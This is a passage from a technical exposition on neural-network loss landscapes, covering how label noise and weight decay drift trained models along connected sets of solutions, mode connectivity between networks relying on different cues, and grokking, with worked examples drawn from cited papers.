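Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*, prove something much stronger. They study a network with one layer of trainable neurons whose outputs it simply adds up,

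f(x) = φ(θ₁·x) + … + φ(θₘ·x),

where θⱼ contains the weights of neuron j and φ is a fixed function such as φ(v) = v³ + v. They show that label noise with a small enough learning rate brings the network, from any starting parameters and with high probability, as close as you like to the lowest trace in the entire zero-loss set. At that minimum, all the neurons respond identically to every training input.

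The zero-loss set is one connected family, so no choice between families arises and there is no conflict with the confinement argument. The theorem requires the training inputs to be linearly independent, so you can choose each neuron's input θⱼ·xᵢ separately for every example. It also requires φ to be strictly increasing, and φ takes every real value exactly once, so you can choose the neurons' outputs just as freely. For zero loss, the outputs for example i only have to add up to the label yᵢ, which is a single linear equation. The solutions to linear equations form a connected set, and translating the outputs back into weights keeps it connected.

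The assumption of independent inputs is strong because it allows no more examples than input dimensions. Gatmiry and colleagues also tried 15 examples in ten dimensions with 30 neurons, where neither their theorem nor this argument for connectedness applies. The neurons gathered into several clusters instead of one.

Li and colleagues prove an equally strong result for a linear model in which each coefficient has the form u² − v², where u and v are trainable parameters. They show that the drift equation leads to the lowest trace on Γ from every starting point on Γ. The proof excludes all points where any parameter is zero. With d coefficients, this splits Γ into 2^(2d) pieces, one for each combination of parameter signs, and the drift can't take a run from one piece to another.

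The result holds anyway because the pieces are mirror images. The model contains only the squares of its parameters, so changing the sign of one of them affects neither the function nor the trace. Every piece therefore leads to an equally flat solution that computes the same thing. (Strictly speaking, this solution lies on the edge of the piece, where some parameters are zero, and the drift approaches it without ever arriving.)

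In both proofs, the motion reaches the flattest solution overall because the flattest solution within reach is always just as flat. This fails on the two lines, where the lowest sharpness is 4 on one and 16 on the other. If shape and background solutions form separate families in a real network, no symmetry makes their lowest sharpness equal, and these theorems give no reason to expect label noise to find the flatter of the two.

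## Are solutions that rely on different cues really disconnected?

The two-line landscape separates shape and background solutions by construction, but they may be connected in real networks. Experimenters do find barriers between networks that rely on different cues, but they mostly measure the loss along the straight line between the two networks, where even two members of the same family can have a high barrier between them.

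### What a barrier measurement can show

Take the earlier two-neuron network that must output 1 for the inputs 1 and −1. In its simplest form it computes

f(x) = max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x),

and its only exact solutions are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Halfway along the straight line between them, both weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for both inputs and the summed squared error is 2. A curved path can get by with a lower peak, but not with none. Both weights have to change sign, and when either of them is zero, the other neuron can respond to only one of the inputs. The loss therefore reaches at least 1 on every path, and the two solutions are separate families.

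Two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons compute the same function, and renumbering the neurons of one removes any barrier between them. A layer with m neurons has m! possible orders, and nothing makes two runs from random starting points settle on the same one. Experimenters therefore often look for the order that best aligns two networks before they measure the loss along the straight line between them, a procedure known as permutation matching.

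But training cannot renumber neurons, so the original networks may still lie in separate families, as they do here, even if the barrier vanishes after matching. If the barrier remains after matching, neuron order probably isn't the explanation, but a curved path may still join the networks.

Two solutions belong to different families only if every path between them crosses a barrier, and no experiment can check every path. A computer search for a low-loss curved path gives an upper limit on the barrier's height. If it finds a path on which the loss rises by 0.02, the true barrier is at most 0.02. If it finds no low-loss path, a better search might still find one.

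The word "basin" can obscure these differences because papers define it differently. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) describes pairs of networks with a high barrier on the straight line between them but a low-loss curve connecting them, and concludes that the two networks lie in the same basin. Under the straight-line definition of Kwok and colleagues, they would lie in different basins.

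### Networks with and without a box cue

Lubana and colleagues tested directly whether low-loss paths join networks that use different cues. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and added a 3 × 3 pixel box to each image in a position that depended on the class. They trained one ResNet-18 on the images with boxes and another on the original images. A box is much easier to detect than a cat or a plane, so the network trained on images with boxes came to rely on them, while the other did not use them.

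Their definition of "different mechanisms" assumes that each image is generated from independent hidden variables, such as the object and the position of the box. An intervention changes only one of these variables. A network is invariant to the intervention if its average loss stays the same when the variable takes random values. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same interventions. The two ResNets were dissimilar by this test, because moving the boxes at random did not affect the accuracy of the network trained without them but made the other much less accurate.

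Lubana and colleagues then examined the straight line between the networks, the straight line after permutation matching, and quadratic curves of the form

θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂.

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two trained networks, and θ₁₂ is a third set of parameters that bends the curve. The researchers chose θ₁₂ by minimising the loss at random points along the curve. Neither straight line stayed at low loss, but they easily found quadratic curves that did. The same pattern held for another image classifier (VGG-13) and for two more datasets with artificial cues.

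The matching result is inconclusive because finding the best order of neurons is computationally intractable and the algorithm only approximates it. Removing the straight-line barrier would require a better match, but the curved paths exist whether or not there is one.

They fitted some curves on images with boxes and others on images without. The curves fitted with boxes are relevant to the choice between cues, because both networks solve that training set, one by using the boxes and the other by ignoring them. A network that relies entirely on boxes fails on images without them, so on those images the two networks aren't alternative solutions to the same task.

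Along a curve fitted on images with boxes, the loss on those images stays low while the response to moved boxes or swapped objects changes. The network therefore switches from one cue to the other while still fitting the training set well. The loss on altered versions of the images did not stay low along a curve fitted to one version, which is what you would expect if the mechanism changes along the way.

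### When different cues rule out a straight path

Solutions that rely on different cues can sometimes be connected by a straight line with no loss barrier. Suppose a linear model f = w₁s + w₂g receives a shape signal s and a background signal g, and both equal the label in every training example. Every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 then fits the training data exactly. These pairs form a straight line that contains both the shape-only solution (1, 0) and the background-only solution (0, 1), and the model's reliance on shape falls steadily from the first to the second.

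Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no reordering of neurons removes the loss barrier on the straight line between two networks, the networks must be mechanistically dissimilar. They prove something closer to the converse for a simplified network with one hidden layer. If two such networks rely on cues of different complexity, no reordering gives them a straight low-loss path. A cue's complexity is the number of linear pieces needed to determine the label from it.

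The argument is about which neurons are active. The network averages the outputs of neurons that are either off or respond linearly. For its output to stay constant along the straight line between two networks, matched neurons must be on for the same training examples. Using a more complex cue requires neurons that switch on for different sets of examples, so the neurons of the two networks cannot match. The theorem doesn't cover cues of equal complexity, as in the linear model above. Lubana and colleagues think this exception rarely matters in practice, because a network that could use several equally simple cues would normally learn all of them.

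They also continued training the box-reliant networks on images without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the network usually remained connected to its starting point by a straight low-loss path, and it still relied on boxes. With a large learning rate, a loss barrier appeared along the straight line, and the network stopped relying on boxes. When every original training image had contained a box, a barrier appeared even at small learning rates, probably because the network had learned nothing reusable about the objects.

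This suggested connectivity-based fine-tuning, a method for changing which cue a network relies on. It adds a term that pushes the loss up to 1 along the straight line between the fine-tuned network and the original. Another term makes the network's internal response to each class similar with and without boxes.

The new method was tried, using 2,500 clean images, on networks trained with boxes in 60% of their images. When the boxes were in random positions, accuracy was 23.6% after ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate and 73.4% with the new method. When the box indicated one class and the object belonged to another, the ordinarily fine-tuned network still predicted the box's class 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.75% for the new method.

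The barrier term accounts for only part of the improvement. Without it, accuracy with random boxes was still 69.3%. It mattered more on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset, where removing it lowered accuracy from 36.4% to 17.5%. Creating a straight-line barrier can therefore help change the cue a network relies on, although the earlier curves show that such a barrier does not disconnect the two solutions.

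### One hundred copies of BERT

The box experiment trained networks on different data so that they would rely on different cues. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied models whose training data was the same. The models came from McCoy and colleagues, who had fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, on MNLI. The task in MNLI is to decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first. All the copies started from the same pretrained parameters and differed only in the random order of the data and the random initial values of the final classification layer.

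"The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat". A model that only checks for word overlap accepts both. The diagnostic set HANS contains many pairs like the second, so it can distinguish models that do equally well on ordinary sentence pairs.

Juneja and colleagues measured the barrier on the straight line between two models θ₁ and θ₂ as

BH(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of { L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)] },

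where α runs from 0 to 1. This is the largest amount by which the loss exceeds a straight interpolation between its values at the ends. It can miss a ridge in the middle of a dip. If the loss at five evenly spaced points is 1, 0, 0.5, 0 and 1, the barrier height is zero, although there is clearly a ridge between the two low points. Their convexity gap catches it by taking the largest barrier height on any part of the line:

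CG(θ₁, θ₂) = max over γ and β of BH(γθ₁ + (1 − γ)θ₂, βθ₁ + (1 − β)θ₂),

with γ and β also between 0 and 1. In the example it is 0.5.

They estimated the gap for every pair of models, using 512 sentence pairs and steps of one tenth along each line, and grouped the models by these gaps. This gave one cluster of 88 models and another of 12. Average accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs was almost the same, 84.4% in the large cluster and 83.9% in the small one. On the word-overlap traps, it was 30.1% in the large cluster and 9.6% in the small one. All 12 models in the small cluster scored well below the large cluster's average on the traps.

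Models in the small cluster behaved much as if they ignored word order. Those in the large cluster were sensitive to syntax, but 30.1% is still worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question. They tended to judge that a sentence implies any other sentence that appears inside it as a grammatical unit. Such a model might conclude from "If the dog barked, the cat ran" that the dog barked. The clusters therefore correspond to two different, imperfect cues.

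Sharpness did not explain the difference. Juneja and colleagues measured it as the largest rise in loss within a small box around a model's parameters, rather than by the trace. This measure only weakly predicted accuracy on the word-overlap traps, and cluster membership predicted it much better.

Neuron order does not seem to explain the clusters either. A matching algorithm applied within each of BERT's attention heads found no reordering that improved the alignment. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, joined the early layers of one of these models directly to the later layers of another. Accuracy barely fell when both models came from the same group. When they came from different groups, accuracy dropped sharply only if the join came after about three quarters of the layers. The models would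 hardly be this interchangeable if their neurons were in different orders, and their differences seem to lie mainly near the output.

### Trapped, but not walled in

Juneja and colleagues found similar clusters in 100 models fine-tuned on QQP, a task that asks whether two questions mean the same thing. During fine-tuning, models well inside either cluster moved closer to its centre, while some word-overlap models near the boundary moved towards the other cluster. The researchers conclude that the clusters are distinct local minima that can trap a run.

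A result in their appendix complicates this conclusion. They easily found curved paths connecting a word-overlap model for MNLI to a syntax-sensitive one, with nearly constant ordinary loss along the paths. Loss on the word-overlap traps peaked along the way, so models on the path behaved differently from one another even though they fitted the ordinary task about equally well. On the straight line between the two models, the ordinary loss peaked but the loss on the traps did not.

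So the experiment shows that models stay in their clusters, but not that a high-loss barrier surrounds each cluster. A run may stay in its cluster because finding the curve takes a deliberate search that ordinary training doesn't perform.

The match between clusters and cues is also less clear on the other tasks. On QQP, the average score on questions with scrambled words was 0.436 in one cluster and 0.424 in the other, and the clusters differed more consistently on ordinary questions. Juneja and colleagues accept that word overlap may not be the right description of the difference between these clusters. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only one of 48 models stood apart.

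The clusters also depend on how the models were trained. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, showed no clear clusters on MNLI, although its barriers were about as high. Training BERT's classification layer alone before fine-tuning everything else made the gaps much smaller. The distance between two models in parameter space also predicted their behaviour well, so the barriers may not be the most important factor.

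### How low are the paths between trained networks?

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) concludes that the solutions found in practice are all connected, and adds that points along the curves between them compute different functions. If this is right, a single family can easily contain solutions that rely on different cues.

Some of the older evidence needs checking, however. Many researchers rely on code that Garipov and colleagues released with their 2018 work on curved paths. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) shows that running the code's example training command twice gives two nearly identical networks. A path between near-copies provides little evidence about networks trained separately. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) therefore counts two networks as independent only if they have different random starting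 parameters and share no early training. This problem doesn't affect the box experiment's main finding, because its two networks demonstrably used different cues.

The highest loss on the best path between two solutions also depends on the optimiser. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, trained four kinds of small network on images of handwritten digits, one of them to reconstruct the images. They compared SGD with a quasi-Newton method, which chooses its steps using an estimate of the loss's curvature and has no mini-batch noise. For each method they kept 48 of 75 solutions and searched for paths between 300 random pairs. Each path was a straight line plus ten sine-shaped bends, adjusted to keep the loss low, and they recorded the highest loss on it.

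Paths between SGD solutions had lower peak loss than paths between quasi-Newton solutions in every case except the network that reconstructed images, even though the quasi-Newton method reached lower training loss. Yu and Morozov infer that SGD finds smoother and better-connected regions. But the methods differ in both noise and their use of curvature, and the experiment cannot separate these effects. The measured peaks are also only upper limits, since a path with more bends might have a lower peak.

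No numerical search of this kind can show that the loss is exactly zero along a path. Cross-entropy loss never reaches exactly zero, so looking for a zero-loss path between classifiers trained with it hardly makes sense. It is more useful to ask whether two networks are connected within a sublevel set, the set of parameters whose loss is below some small level. The answer may depend on the level, since two networks could be connected below a loss of 0.1 but disconnected below 0.01.

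### What width guarantees

Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, give a construction that works for any two cues. Suppose a shape network uses only the left half of the neurons in each hidden layer, and a background network of the same size uses only the right half. Start with the shape network. Its right-hand neurons have no influence on the output, so you can give them the background network's internal weights without changing anything. Then reduce the output weights on the left while increasing those on the right. At a fraction t of the way, the output is

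(1 − t) × (shape output) + t ×.

If both networks give the correct output on every training example, so does this average. The loss therefore stays at zero along the whole path, so the two solutions belong to one family. Halfway along the path, the network relies equally on shape and background.

Trained networks normally use all their neurons, so the theorem needs a condition. A solution is ε-dropout stable if you can switch off at least half the neurons in each hidden layer and rescale the others without raising the loss by more than ε. The same must hold if you start from any later layer and leave the earlier ones intact. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that any two such solutions are connected by a path on which the loss exceeds that of the worse solution by at most ε. *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2019) uses the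 same link between dropout stability and connectivity.

Real networks come reasonably close to this condition. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that small convolutional networks for handwritten digits were fairly dropout stable even when trained without dropout. They also used a related condition, noise stability, to build a path between two VGG-11 networks trained with dropout. Loss stayed fairly low along this path, but on the straight line between the two networks it rose to 2.34 and accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing.

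Nguyen's theorems place no condition on the solutions, so they cover both exact and approximate solutions, whatever cues they use, but they require enormous width. *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2019) proves that every sublevel set is connected if the first hidden layer has at least twice as many neurons as there are training examples. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2021) proves the stronger version mentioned earlier, which needs only N + 1 neurons for N examples, and notes that N are not always enough. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the required width is 50,001.

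A network with one hidden layer shows roughly why one neuron makes the difference. With N neurons whose responses to the N examples are linearly independent, some choice of output weights fits any labels. You can therefore move the hidden weights from one solution to another, adjusting the output weights to preserve the fit, as long as the responses stay independent. With exactly N neurons, the responses are dependent wherever a single equation holds, and those places can form walls across the parameter space. With N + 1 neurons, dependence typically requires two equations to hold at once, so a path can go around the places where it occurs.

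The hyperbola ab = 1 is the case N = 1. With one neuron, the wall is b = 0, and it separates the two branches. With a second neuron the condition for an exact fit becomes a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 1, and there is a route from a₁ = b₁ = 1 to a₁ = b₁ = −1:

1. With a₂ = 0, set b₂ to 1.
2. Lower a₁ from 1 to 0 while raising a₂ from 0 to 1.
3. The first neuron is now idle, so change b₁ from 1 to −1.
4. Lower a₁ from 0 to −1 while lowering a₂ from 1 to 0.

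The sum a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ is 1 throughout, so the loss never rises.

Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) show in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* that solutions can be connected with far less width, but their result does not cover solutions that rely on different cues. They assume that the smallest network that can fit the data has only one solution, apart from the order of its neurons. If that network has three hidden neurons, there are six isolated solutions, one for each order. Adding a fourth neuron joins all six into a single connected set made of 60 flat pieces. In deeper networks, one extra neuron per hidden layer is enough to connect the solutions.

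However, all the points in this set compute the same function. Şimşek and colleagues prove that the set contains every exact solution, but only for two-layer networks with certain activation functions, and only when the dataset has infinitely many examples covering every possible input. Such a dataset would include cows on sand and camels on grass, so a network that relies on the background could not fit it.

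This leaves a gap in the theory of Lubana and colleagues. They cite this theorem to argue that one extra neuron per layer guarantees a zero-loss path between solutions with different mechanisms, because the data distribution plays no role in the proof. But the assumption of complete data excludes such solutions. Nguyen's theorem, which requires much wider networks, does support their general claim that enough width connects different mechanisms. Their curves are still good evidence for the networks they tested.

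### When "disconnected" is literally true

Small networks can have families of solutions that no path at zero loss connects. Examples include the two-neuron network at the start of this section and the minimal networks of Şimşek and colleagues. In both, the separate solutions differ only in neuron order, so the choice between them does not affect behaviour.

A constraint can separate solutions that behave differently. In the linear model with shape weight w₁ and background weight w₂, the solutions (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on a straight line of exact fits. If only one weight is allowed to be nonzero, they become the only exact solutions, and any allowed path between them has to pass through (0, 0), where the model outputs zero for every input.

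Extra neurons alone do not guarantee that solutions are connected. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that for a two-layer network of any width, there is a dataset for which some exact solutions are disconnected, even though a network with two hidden neurons could fit the same data. Their result is consistent with Nguyen's because they choose the dataset after fixing the width, so it can contain more examples than the network has neurons. A theorem for ordinary widths therefore needs an assumption about the data or about which solutions training finds.

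For the ResNets and BERT models in these experiments, "disconnected" means only that no straight low-loss path joins the networks. In both experiments, the search found a curved path along which the cue the network relied on changed while loss on the training task stayed low. So even if drift stays within one family, a network like these is not guaranteed to keep its cue during training.

Even if a path connects two solutions, training may not follow it. Kuditipudi and colleagues stress that connectivity does not make good solutions easy for a local search to find. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the loss typically curves more sharply in the middle of such paths, so noise pushes a run back towards the end it came from.

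## When does drift change which cue a model uses?

Drift can change which cue a model uses only if a low-loss path connects the two cues and the quantity that drift lowers falls along that path. In the earlier linear model f = w₁s + w₂g, the exact solutions form a straight line from shape alone to background alone, but the quantity does not fall along it. With squared loss, the Hessian of a linear model doesn't depend on the weights, so every point on the line is equally sharp. Label noise doesn't cause random movement along the line either. The shape signal s and the background signal g are equal in every training example, so each step changes both weights by the same amount, and w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value throughout training.

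The result is different if you write each weight as a difference of two squares. The model can still represent the same functions, but sharpness now varies among the solutions.

### Finding a few relevant cues among many

This is the model for which Li and colleagues proved that drift reaches the lowest trace. Its weights are wⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ², and training adjusts the u's and v's. Let zᵢⱼ be the value of cue j in example i, with n examples and d cues. At an exact fit, the trace of the Hessian is

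tr H = (4/n) Σⱼ (Σᵢ zᵢⱼ²)(uⱼ² + vⱼ²).

Many pairs of uⱼ and vⱼ give the same weight wⱼ. Among these pairs, the sum uⱼ² + vⱼ² is smallest when uⱼ or vⱼ is zero, and it then equals |wⱼ|. Minimising the trace therefore means minimising a weighted sum of the |wⱼ|. If every cue value is 1 or −1, all cues count equally in this sum, and drift minimises 4Σ|wⱼ|. This tends to produce sparse solutions, in which most weights are zero.

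Suppose that only κ of the d cues determine the label, and that the cue values are random signs or Gaussian. Li and colleagues prove that label noise then brings the model as close as you like to the true weights from almost any start, using a number of examples proportional to κ ln d. This requires a small enough learning rate η and takes on the order of 1/η² steps. The chance of failure shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. An earlier proof by HaoChen and colleagues needed about κ² examples and a learning rate that changed in three phases.

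Noise-free gradient descent does much worse if all the parameters start out large and equal. It then tends to spread the weight over many cues and needs a number of examples proportional to d, the number of cues. With 10,000 cues and 1,000 Gaussian examples, its expected squared error is at least 90% of that of a model that always outputs zero. If ten of those cues matter (κ = 10), κ ln d is only about 92, though the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it.

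The signs of the u's and v's divide the solutions into pieces, and drift stays within one piece. Each piece contains every predictor that fits the data, because uⱼ² − vⱼ² can take any value even if all the u's and v's are positive. Each piece is also connected, because the equations for fitting the data are linear in the squares uⱼ² and vⱼ², which can be any positive numbers. Drift can therefore change the predictor from one that uses all the cues to one that uses a few without leaving its piece.

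Zhang and colleagues report a similar tendency in networks. At the same level of sparsity, networks trained with label noise performed better than those trained with ordinary SGD.

### A strong cue and a weak one

Sparsity means using few cues, but not necessarily the intended ones. To see which cue drift favours when either would do, take one training example with label 1, in which the first cue has the value 2 and the second has the value 1. (The calculation is the same for many examples with labels y = 1 or −1, if the cues are always 2y and y.) An exact fit requires

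2w₁ + w₂ = 1.

The strong cue alone fits with weights (½, 0), and the weak cue alone fits with (0, 1). The trace is 16(u₁² + v₁²) + 4(u₂² + v₂²). If neither weight is negative, the lowest trace for given weights is 16w₁ + 4w₂, which equals 4 + 8w₁ on the line of exact fits. This minimum falls steadily from 8 for the strong cue alone to 4 for the weak cue alone, and solutions with a negative weight are sharper than the weak cue alone, so drift leads to the weak cue.

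Training from small equal weights first moves the model the other way, toward the strong cue. If r is the model's error relative to the noisy label, one step multiplies u₁ by 1 − 4ηr and u₂ by 1 − 2ηr, so u₁ grows twice as fast in percentage terms. When all four parameters start at 0.01, gradient flow raises u₁ about 70-fold, to 0.705, and u₂ about 8-fold, to 0.084. The v's shrink and have little effect. At this point the strong cue supplies 99.3% of the output.

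The quantity to follow from here on is u₁/u₂². Each step multiplies it by

(1 − 4ηr)/(1 − 2ηr)² = 1 − 4η²r²/(1 − 2ηr)².

As with the hyperbola, the terms proportional to η cancel, and the rest lowers the ratio whatever the sign of the error. With label errors of size σ, the ratio falls by a fraction of about 4η²σ² per step. For η = 0.01 and σ = 1, the run fits the example with the strong cue within about 200 steps. The two cues contribute equally after roughly 11,000 steps, and the weak cue supplies 99% of the output after roughly 17,500. From the first fit onwards, the loss on the clean label averages no more than about 0.02. Drift has replaced the strong cue with the weak one without crossing a barrier. If you had stopped training after 1,000 steps, you would have concluded that the model uses the strong cue.

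The ratio u₂²/u₁ also shows why the run can't get stuck at the strong cue, where only u₁ is nonzero. That point is stationary for the drift equation, so a run that started with u₂ = 0 would stay there. But from any other start, the ratio is positive and noise only raises it, and the run could approach that point only if the ratio fell to zero. Li and colleagues rule out the wrong end points of the general model in much the same way. They construct a quantity that equals minus infinity at such a point but increases whenever the run comes near it.

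"Strong" and "weak" refer only to numerical size here. Doubling the weak cue's value before training makes the two cues equal and removes the preference. If both have the value 1, the lowest trace is 4 for every split with nonnegative weights. Each step also multiplies u₁ and u₂ by the same factor, so their ratio never changes, and their starting values determine how much the model relies on each cue. Drift leads to whichever cue has the smaller values, whether that is shape or the background.

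The optimiser also affects which cue a model uses. Li, Wen and Lyu proved that Adam with label noise lowers the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries. For the cues with values 2 and 1, this sum is 4u₁ + 2u₂ when both u's are positive and the v's are zero. It is 2.83 for the strong cue alone and 2 for the weak cue alone, but it peaks at 3.46 in between, where u₁ and u₂ are both about 0.58. A run that has fitted the example mainly with the strong cue starts on the strong cue's side of this peak. If the sum only decreases from there, the run returns to the strong cue, whereas SGD would move it to the weak one. With two equal cues, the sum is lowest at either cue alone, so Adam would strengthen whichever cue the model already used more.

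*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) solves a model exactly and finds that label noise can bias training towards either flatter or sharper solutions, depending on how unevenly the problem is scaled (its condition number).

### Neurons that all come to respond alike

In the nonlinear network of Gatmiry and colleagues, f(x) = φ(θ₁·x) + … + φ(θₘ·x), all exact solutions belong to one family. This is because you can choose each neuron's output on each example freely, as long as the outputs add up to the label. The theorem requires independent inputs, and the first and third derivatives of φ must stay above some positive constant. Convergence is guaranteed to be fast if φ also satisfies βφ″ ≤ (φ′)²φ‴ for some positive β. The function φ(v) = v³ + v meets all the conditions on φ.

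The trace is the sum of φ′(θⱼ·xᵢ)² over all neurons and examples. You can see why its minimum makes the neurons alike by shifting a little output on one example from one neuron to another, which leaves the total unchanged. Raising a neuron's output by a small amount δ changes the trace by 2φ″(θⱼ·xᵢ)δ. At the minimum no such shift can help, so φ″ must have the same value for every neuron. Since φ″ is strictly increasing, all the neurons must receive the same input,

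θⱼ·xᵢ = φ⁻¹(yᵢ/m).

Suppose a network has two neurons with activation φ(v) = v³ + v and one training example with label 2. If one neuron produces the whole output, the neurons' inputs are 1 and 0 and the trace is 17. If both neurons contribute equally, each input is about 0.68 and the trace is about 11.5. The two networks also compute different functions. If you halve the example's input, the first outputs about 0.63 and the second about 0.76.

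Drift therefore changes how this network generalises, but it can't change the balance between cues that always coincide. Suppose one coordinate of the input carries shape, another carries the background, and the two are equal in every training example. Each update to θⱼ is a combination of training inputs, so it changes the neuron's shape weight and background weight by the same amount, and the difference between them stays at its initial value. The neurons end up responding identically to every training image, but they may respond differently from one another when shape and background disagree, as in an image of a cow on sand.

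When the inputs are not independent, the network may need more than one kind of neuron. Gatmiry and colleagues tried six examples in five dimensions, where identical responses could not fit the data. The neurons' responses settled into two dimensions, the smallest number that could fit it.

### Drift from weight decay

Drift doesn't have to come from noise. With weight decay, each training step also shrinks every parameter by a small fraction, which amounts to adding (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, study gradient flow with a very small λ. They prove that the run first behaves as if there were no weight decay and approaches the solution Φ(θ(0)). After a time of order 1/λ, it begins to move noticeably along the set of solutions, in the direction that shortens the parameter vector fastest. With time measured in units of 1/λ,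 the motion follows

dθ/dt = −P(θ)θ,

where P(θ) is the projection onto the directions along the set. The set in the theorem is a single connected component, so weight decay in this limit cannot change the family any more than label noise can.

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) gives an example with two cues. A linear model ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ trains on a single example, x₁ = x₂ = 1 with label 2. Within about ten steps, its weights are near (0, 2), so it uses only the second input. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moves the weights to about (1, 1) while the loss stays close to zero. Label noise could not have caused this shift, because the two inputs are equal and the noise would have left w₁ − w₂ unchanged.

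Both papers offer this drift as an explanation of grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but only much later begins to do well on new data. In one experiment, Boursier and colleagues trained a model to fill in a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 from half its entries. By time 1 (time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate), the model fitted the known entries but predicted the missing ones poorly. From about time 100, all but three of its singular values began to decay. By about time 10,000 it had recovered the original matrix, while the training loss stayed near zero.

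Musat shows the same kind of change with the training loss at exactly zero. The task is addition modulo 37, where the sum starts again from 0 after reaching 36. The simulation moves the first layer of a two-layer network according to an approximate equation for weight decay, and after every step it recomputes the second layer so that the network fits all the training pairs. Test accuracy was no better than guessing for the first 500 steps but reached 100% after about 2,000. Because the weights moved in small steps and the fit stayed exact, this is good evidence that a solution that has only memorised its examples and one that can add belong to the same family. The simulation isn't ordinary training, though. When Musat trained small networks in the ordinary way, their updates agreed best with the predicted direction as they began to generalise.

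Drift does not always take a model from memorisation to a general rule. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, trained a small transformer on addition modulo 97. It grokked when they chose half of the number pairs at random for training. When they always put (a, b) and (b, a) in the same set, whether training or validation, validation accuracy stayed low in all ten runs. A random half contains at least one order of about 75% of the pairs, compared with about 50% for the matched split. Grokking gradually came back as they reduced the share of matched pairs towards 70%. So with the same optimiser and the same number of examples, whether a model memorises or learns a general rule can depend on which examples it trains on.

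Tian and colleagues also found a path between two separately trained networks that had both grokked, along which the loss stayed below 0.0015. They conjecture that all the solutions at this loss level form one connected region. But both ends of their path had learned the rule, so the path doesn't show how a memorising network reaches such a solution. Their account of the late movement also differs from drift in the strict sense. They use cross-entropy loss, which can keep falling after the network classifies every training example correctly, so part of the movement may be descent.

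Weight decay and label noise can favour opposite cues. In the u² − v² model with cue values 2 and 1, the smallest possible squared length of the parameter vector is |w₁| + |w₂|. This is ½ for the strong cue alone and 1 for the weak cue alone, so weight decay leads to the strong cue. Each step of weight decay raises the ratio u₁/u₂² by a fraction of about ηλ, while label noise lowers it by about 4η²σ². To this approximation, the strong cue wins if

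λ > 4ησ²

and the weak cue wins if λ is smaller. With η = 0.01 and a common weight decay of 0.0005, the tipping point is at σ ≈ 0.11. A small change in the amount of noise on either side of it would reverse the cue that a long enough run ends up using.

The general theory doesn't yet cover these end points. When a model drops a cue completely, some of its parameters go to zero, where the set of solutions isn't smooth. Boursier and colleagues leave convergence to such points as an open problem. Their theorem also excludes classification tasks that the network can fit perfectly, because without weight decay the parameters then grow indefinitely.

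### Entropic barriers

In the two-cue example, SGD changes which cue the model uses because sharpness falls along the whole path. Adam's measure first rises, which makes the middle of the same path an entropic barrier. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab looked for such barriers between image classifiers in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*.

They explain the effect with a particle in a valley whose loss is

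V(x, y) = ½g(y)x².

The floor of the valley runs along x = 0, and g(y) gives the steepness of the walls at position y. Noise of strength T shakes the particle equally in both directions. Across the valley, its position x fluctuates quickly with variance T/g(y). The slope along the valley is ½g′(y)x², which averages to ½T g′(y)/g(y). The particle therefore moves as if the floor had a height of

(T/2) ln g(y),

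and noise pushes it towards places where the valley is wide. (The paper gives this height as T ln g(y), but its own formula for V implies the factor ½.)

In the long run, the time the particle spends at each place is proportional to 1/√g(y). If the walls are four times as steep in one stretch as in another of the same length, the particle spends half as much time in the steeper stretch. Increasing the noise strength T makes the particle move along the valley faster, but doesn't change the share of time it spends in each stretch.

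This barrier is weak if there is only one steep direction, but a network may have thousands of steep directions. If the curvature doubles in 1,000 directions at once, the proportion of time falls by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰. This figure doesn't apply directly to SGD, because mini-batch noise is stronger in some directions than others. But it shows how modest increases in curvature could add up to a barrier that a run practically never crosses.

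Di Carlo and colleagues trained Wide ResNets, a type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds and connected pairs of them by low-loss paths using an algorithm called AutoNEB. AutoNEB places a row of networks on the straight line between the two trained networks and links them as if by springs. It then moves each one downhill at right angles to the path and inserts more networks wherever the loss between neighbours is still high. The loss along the finished paths was often lower than at the ends, but the trace of the Hessian and its largest eigenvalue both rose sharply towards the middle. They also estimated the leading part of the Hessian's spectrum on one path and found that all of that part shifted upwards.

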